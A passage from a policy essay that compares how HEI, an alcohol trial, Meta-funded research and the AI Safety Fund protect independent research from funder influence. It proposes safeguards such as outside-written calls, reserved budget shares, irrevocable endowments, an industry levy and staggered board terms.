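| Who controls data or access? | HEI can inspect all the data | The trial's researchers | Meta | Developers, for tests of closed models |
| Who can delay publication? | HEI's reviewers, though researchers may publish in journals | Untested, because the trial ended early | Academics controlled the papers but relied on Meta for data | The fund's announcements don't say |
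| Who decides on renewal? | The EPA and the companies, every five years | NIH and the companies | Meta | The Forum and its donors |

HEI does best at protecting results and the choice of recipients, but none of the four fully protects the choice of topic. Peer review can't protect it, because reviewers only see the proposals that a call invites. Lotteries have the same weakness, because if a call covers only biosecurity, every winner will be a biosecurity project.

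A better design would have people outside the industry write the calls for proposals, including some who are likely to be harmed, such as older job applicants or fraud victims. It could also set aside part of the budget for any AI risk that researchers propose. If the AI Safety Fund had reserved 30% of its latest round, about $1.5 million would have been available for subjects its founders hadn't listed, enough for three average-sized projects.

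Donors could also give ten years of funding at the start, with no right to take it back. The fund's board could then pay for research on when to withdraw a model from sale, without worrying about losing next year's money. This protection is weaker if the board expects to ask the same donors for more in year nine, or if the gift consists of shares in AI companies that the fund can't sell.

A levy, a compulsory charge on companies, is the strongest option because companies can't stop paying. David Michaels, who told the National Academies workshop about the tobacco industry's methods, favours this principle for polluters. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), he praises HEI's balanced funding and argues that companies should pay for research on their products without controlling it. A 0.1% levy on an AI company with yearly revenue of $50 billion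 would raise $50 million a year, about five times what the AI Safety Fund started with. But a levy would need a law, and companies would lobby over who ran the fund and what it could study. A milder option is a legal duty to test for certain harms, which could give AI companies a reason to set up a joint institute, as it led car makers to set up HEI.

Public funders have agendas too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues put federal grants for research on misinformation at $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, compared with the $43.8 billion that Meta alone spent on all research and development in 2024. The next administration cut back or ended much of this work. Truthout's *This Researcher Studied How Climate Change Hurts Children* reports that it also cancelled grants on subjects such as how heat and air pollution affect children, and that an EPA spokesperson defended the cuts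 by attacking the previous administration's "radical agenda". The alcohol trial failed differently, because the officials wanted much the same result as the companies did.

A president who could replace the board of a levy-funded institute could make it drop a subject as fast as any company could. Long, staggered terms for board members would make that harder, as would letting several bodies appoint them. These safeguards would also make the institute slower to respond to new risks, which is a real drawback in a field where models improve every few months.
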